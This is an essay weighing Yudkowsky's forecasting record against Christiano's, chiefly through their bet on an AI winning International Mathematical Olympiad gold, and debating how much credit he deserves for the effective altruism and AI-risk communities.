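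In a December 1998 exchange found by a commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Nick Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. Yudkowsky later adopted this view, and he deserves credit for doing so early and working out its consequences, but Bostrom held it first. By Garfinkel's reasoning about Karnofsky, the change of mind also counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because it shows that he could abandon a position on which he had built his plans.

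### Odds on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether AI would improve in sudden jumps or more gradually, and looked for predictions on which they differed. They settled on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected few big surprises, first put the chance at less than 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky said it was at least 16%.

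Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be capable of winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge. The Grand Challenge also required developers to publish the AI's code beforehand. Yudkowsky called this a foolish obstacle and estimated only whether an AI would have the technical ability. Christiano said Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if he won, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's.

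In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. But Simon Willison explains on his weblog that people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access. Yudkowsky won on the question he and Christiano had meant to ask, though the full Grand Challenge remained unmet because neither company had published its model's code in advance.

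Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1. If no AI had won, they should have favoured Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* worked out a similar split using play-money stakes. Christiano had explained the imbalance during the original discussion. With estimates of 4% and 12%, he would need eight such questions to go his way to double his weight, because (0.96/0.88)⁸ is about 2.

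Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, so his Brier score on the question is about 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano and 0.25 for someone who said 50% (lower is better). He had a larger lead over the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a very similar event 2.3%. His probability was about seven times theirs.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If the organisers had set two problems as hard as the sixth, both models would probably have missed gold, and Yudkowsky would have lost a little credit instead of gaining some.

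The result is also weak evidence about extinction. A reader who gives equal weight to Yudkowsky's estimate of about 95% and another forecaster's 20% would get an average of 57.5%. Doubling Yudkowsky's relative weight would raise the average to 70%, but the result justifies doubling it only if skill at predicting mathematics contests carries over completely to predicting whether AI will kill everyone. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which treats the medal as evidence about when powerful AI would arrive, not about whether anyone would survive it.

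### The community's record and Yudkowsky's

The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was dismayed to find so many people discussing AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. In 2026 he wrote that he had been extremely wrong, and that he now had much more trust in the people who had predicted transformative AI. He named several he had met at the conference, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris. He also praised the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford had made for AI in 2025, which erred mainly by underestimating how much money AI companies would earn.

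This is a point in the community's favour from someone who once argued against it. Matthews now works for the successor to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, so he is no longer an outsider. He also admitted he couldn't remember everyone he had met in 2015, and the people who became prominent are presumably easier to remember. He acknowledged similar speculation had gone badly wrong among the Extropians, the futurists on whose mailing list Yudkowsky and Bostrom had their 1998 exchange.

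Critics doubted that the community had made much difference. One argued that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous AI a familiar idea long ago, and that companies would have wanted to understand and control their products anyway. Another reader, who had once thought AI would come to nothing, replied that the community had been right about how fast AI would improve, even if it had achieved nothing, and that whether it had reduced the risk was a separate debate.

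The essay supports trusting Yudkowsky only on the views he shared with the others. Matthews stressed that they disagreed widely about how dangerous AI was, but all believed it might soon matter enormously. If Yudkowsky and Christiano both gave that an 80% chance, being right about it raises their credibility by the same amount and doesn't show which of them to believe about extinction. Someone who cites Cotra's forecasts to support Yudkowsky's 95% estimate is crediting him with her record.

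### What would have happened without him

Any assessment of Yudkowsky's effects depends on what other people would have done if he had never written anything. The critic thought Yudkowsky was the person most responsible for effective altruists' habit of stating probabilities and making bets. A commenter replied that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, and that Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* came out in 2005, the year before Yudkowsky began his best-known essays. The critic accepted that this reduced Yudkowsky's share of the credit, but suspected that the community would have had little connection with Hanson without Yudkowsky, although someone else had found Yudkowsky through Hanson.

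Others had learned the same ideas elsewhere. Garfinkel, describing his own education, noted that Carl Shulman had made a similar point and that John Halstead had mentioned how he came across some of the ideas. A philosopher in the discussion pointed to John Broome, an Oxford ethicist known for his work on expected utility. Broome co-supervised the doctorates of Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, two founders of effective altruism, and advised MacAskill to contact Ord before the two had met. The movement clearly could have begun with an interest in probability and value without Yudkowsky's writing, although it might have paid less attention to bias and AI.

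His influence on the subject of AI risk was surely greater. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many academics to take the danger seriously, and Branwen described it as Yudkowsky's work with an Oxford logo added. The commenter who found the 1998 exchange objected that some of the book's main ideas had passed from Bostrom to Yudkowsky. Another reader noticed that one chapter uses many of the terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been exchanging ideas for so long that probably no one can divide the credit precisely.

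Shah thought that even without Yudkowsky, Bostrom's book might well have appeared and the computer scientist Stuart Russell might still have given talks about building AI that shares human values. He also took into account the machine-learning researchers who had dismissed AI risk because Yudkowsky put them off. Nobody knows how many there were, or how many of them would have taken an interest if they had first heard the argument from someone else.

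Karnofsky's change of mind shows how hard it is to judge influence, even with a detailed written account. One commenter read his retrospective as evidence that Yudkowsky and his institute had repelled Karnofsky and delayed his support by four years, until *Superintelligence* came out. Branwen read the same document as showing that the community Yudkowsky had started steadily persuaded him. Karnofsky had assumed that experts had good answers to the arguments for AI risk, and later discovered that the experts had hardly thought about those arguments. Garfinkel agreed with Branwen's reading, but didn't think it was a reason to defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than to Karnofsky's.

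Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A commenter on Matthews's essay suggested that early warnings about AI might have started the race to build it sooner, by exciting the people who later founded and funded the leading companies. If so, Yudkowsky could have been right about the danger and still have increased it.

### What the two ledgers leave in dispute

Branwen could be right that Yudkowsky created the field, and Garfinkel could also be right that he is overconfident, because the first claim is about his influence and the second is about his beliefs. The dispute over who taught effective altruists to use probabilities has no bearing on whom they should believe, and neither does the number of researchers Yudkowsky put off.

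Even with the records separated, Garfinkel and his critic would still disagree about whether the arguments for AI risk justify a figure above 50%, and about how much Yudkowsky's mistakes at 20 reveal about his judgment in his forties. More forecasts from the years between would help with the second question, but Yudkowsky made few with dates and probabilities.

Christiano expects methods developed on weaker AI systems to teach researchers a lot about controlling stronger ones, while Yudkowsky expects such methods to fail once a system becomes powerful enough to be truly dangerous. Experiments could at least partly test this disagreement before any catastrophe. If the methods keep working as AI improves, that should count against Yudkowsky, although he could reply that no system is that powerful yet.

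AI had not killed everyone by October 2026. People who put the chance that it would do so this century at 5% and people who put it at 95% could both have expected that, so it is weak evidence about which of them is right.
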